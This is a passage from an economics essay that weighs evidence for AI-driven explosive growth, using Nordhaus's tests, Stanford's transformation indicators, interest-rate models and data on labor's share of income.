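| Productivity growth is rising | No | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Yes |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | No, could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Yes |
| The national accounts miss a growing amount of productivity growth | No | No, too hard to measure |

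If past trends continued, even the two signs that were present would take about a century to reach the levels at which growth exploded in his simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The fourth sign shows how much these tests depend on theory. Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow faster than output. But in an economy where machines do all the work, fast growth requires each dollar of capital to produce more. For 30 percent growth in the simple AK model, capital would have to fall from about two and a half years' worth of output to about seven months' worth. The Stanford researchers dropped this test because capital might first pile up and then become much more productive.

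### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Brynjolfsson's lab now publishes a monthly set of 12 indicators based partly on Nordhaus's list. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rates how strongly each one points toward explosive growth. These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
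| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, TFP and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The supply-chain measures trace each dollar spent on a product back through every supplier and add up the share that goes to owners of capital. If that share reached 100 percent in electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage. In July the share was flat or falling slightly.

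To assign the ratings, the researchers fit a straight trend line to each indicator's data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how far the data tend to stray from the line and for how long. They then simulate thousands of possible values for the present, assuming that the underlying level stopped changing in 2010. They re-estimate the trend in each simulation, which widens the range to allow for errors in the line itself.

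Finally, they compare the latest one-year average with the simulated range. An indicator at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An indicator at or below the 20th counts as evidence against a transformation.

The simulated ranges are an improvement on judging charts by eye, and the pre-2020 baseline keeps the pandemic and the AI boom from influencing the standard of comparison. But because the trend is held at its 2010 level, an indicator can receive a high rating without any recent change. Suppose a share has risen by half a point a year since 1997, and the 95th percentile is 2 points above the share's 2010 level. The share would have passed that cutoff in 2014 and would still count as strong evidence in 2026, even though it had kept rising at the same rate.

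Both of the strong ratings fit this description. The lab says in its notes that the capital share and the share of software and research are continuing their historical upward trends. The researchers chose the 2010 level because they consider the persistence of such a trend evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving toward automation, but to judge whether a trend has broken, they would have to compare each share with its old trend extended to 2026.

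For productivity growth, the same choice makes the test stricter. Output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year from 1997 to 2004 and 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2019, so a straight line fitted to growth in those years slopes downward. It passes through about 1.8 percent in 2010 and would reach 0.4 percent if extended to 2026. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, current growth of 2.4 percent is near the 66th percentile for a reference of 1.8 percent, which is neutral, but near the 91st for a reference of 0.4 percent, which would count as mild evidence of a break. The stricter reference, 1.8 percent, is better here because few economists expected productivity growth to almost stop.

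By the same rough calculation, output per hour would have to grow by about 3.1 percent in a year to count as mild evidence and 4.3 percent to count as strong evidence. Another IT boom, with trend growth of 3 percent, would reach the higher threshold in only about one year out of five, while a jump to 10 percent would reach it almost immediately.

If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would be rated positive (at or above the 80th percentile) by chance. In July 2026 six were, but three of those measure the growing weight of software, research and computing equipment in business assets, so they partly count the same thing. The lab said it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". That is compatible with Brynjolfsson's claim in February, because productivity growth of 2.7 percent would be far from explosive.

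### What interest rates reveal

Investors might expect a break before it appears in any economic statistic. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that such expectations should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. People who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save. In simplified form:

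real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected consumption growth + yearly risk of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. A rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise the real interest rate by 8 percentage points if γ is 1, and by 16 points if γ is 2. Uncertainty about the future pushes the rate down, because it makes people save more.

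Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

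Low rates do not, however, rule out a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, weighted by how much people would value the money in each. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of a future so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A 30-year bond would then lose about 10 percent of its price, which would raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50 percent chance would add only 2.3 points. Bond yields could therefore show that investors did not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but the effect of a one-in-ten chance would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields.

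In other models, interest rates barely rise or even fall. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies invested in 2025 and forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. Such spending makes sense only if the companies expect very large profits. In the model, it implies expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, with a great deal of risk. Yet the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because investors also want protection against that risk.

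Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. AI enriches people who own risky assets such as shares. Those who mainly hold safe bonds may expect to consume less, so they save more and push interest rates down.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

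In the standard theory, with γ equal to 2, the average decline means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or that they saw a slightly smaller chance of extinction or of unlimited abundance. It seems odd that faster AI progress would have either effect, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The results are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but not of how much growth those investors expect.

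For the same reason, Stanford's mild rating of real interest rates is weak evidence about AI. Rates were high compared with the past, but inflation was 3.7 percent in July 2026, and Li reports that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate two or three times by mid-2027.

### If pay stops following productivity

Workers in US nonfarm business received 52.7 percent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Over the previous year, pay per hour rose by 4.2 percent in dollars but only 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent.

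Labor's share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour, if both are adjusted with the same price index. The official pay figure is adjusted with consumer prices, which can rise faster than the prices of what businesses produce, so the 1.7-point gap may overstate the fall in labor's share that year.

Economists would expect labor's share of income to fall if machines were taking over people's work, but also if companies raised their profit margins or wages were slow to catch up with inflation. The Stanford finding that capital's share is still following its old upward trend suggests that AI is not the main cause so far. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. That share, counting all income that doesn't go to workers, is now 47.3 percent. At the rate of increase he used, 0.47 points a year, it would take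 another 70 years to reach 80 percent.

A more immediate problem is that the Kahn-Rich model can miss a break in productivity when pay lags behind. It assumes that pay and consumption eventually grow as fast as productivity, which holds for pay only if labor's share is stable. In the simplified version with a slow trend of 1.3 percent and a fast one of 3 percent, productivity growth of 2.4 percent is about 1.2 times as likely under the fast trend, but real pay growth of 0.7 percent is three times as likely under the slow one. Together, the two figures favor the slow trend by about 2.5 to 1.

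An AI-driven break could make this error much larger. Suppose output per hour grew by 4 percent a year for ten years while labor's share fell from 52.7 to 42.7 percent. Real pay would then grow by only about 1.9 percent a year, closer to the slow trend than to the fast one. The pay data would wrongly count as evidence against a break, and they would be more misleading if AI replaced more workers.

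Measuring consumption instead might not correct the error. Total consumer spending would keep pace with output if the owners of AI companies spent their gains, but if they reinvested most of the money in more data centers, consumption would also lag behind output when the economy was growing fastest.

Pay is worth keeping in the model, since weak pay growth was the first sign in 2005 that the IT boom had ended. Economists could let labor's share have its own trend and compare the results with and without the pay data. If productivity growth rose to 4 percent while pay lagged, a difference between the two results would itself suggest automation. With productivity growing at 2.4 percent, a low labor share is more likely to mean that profits have risen.
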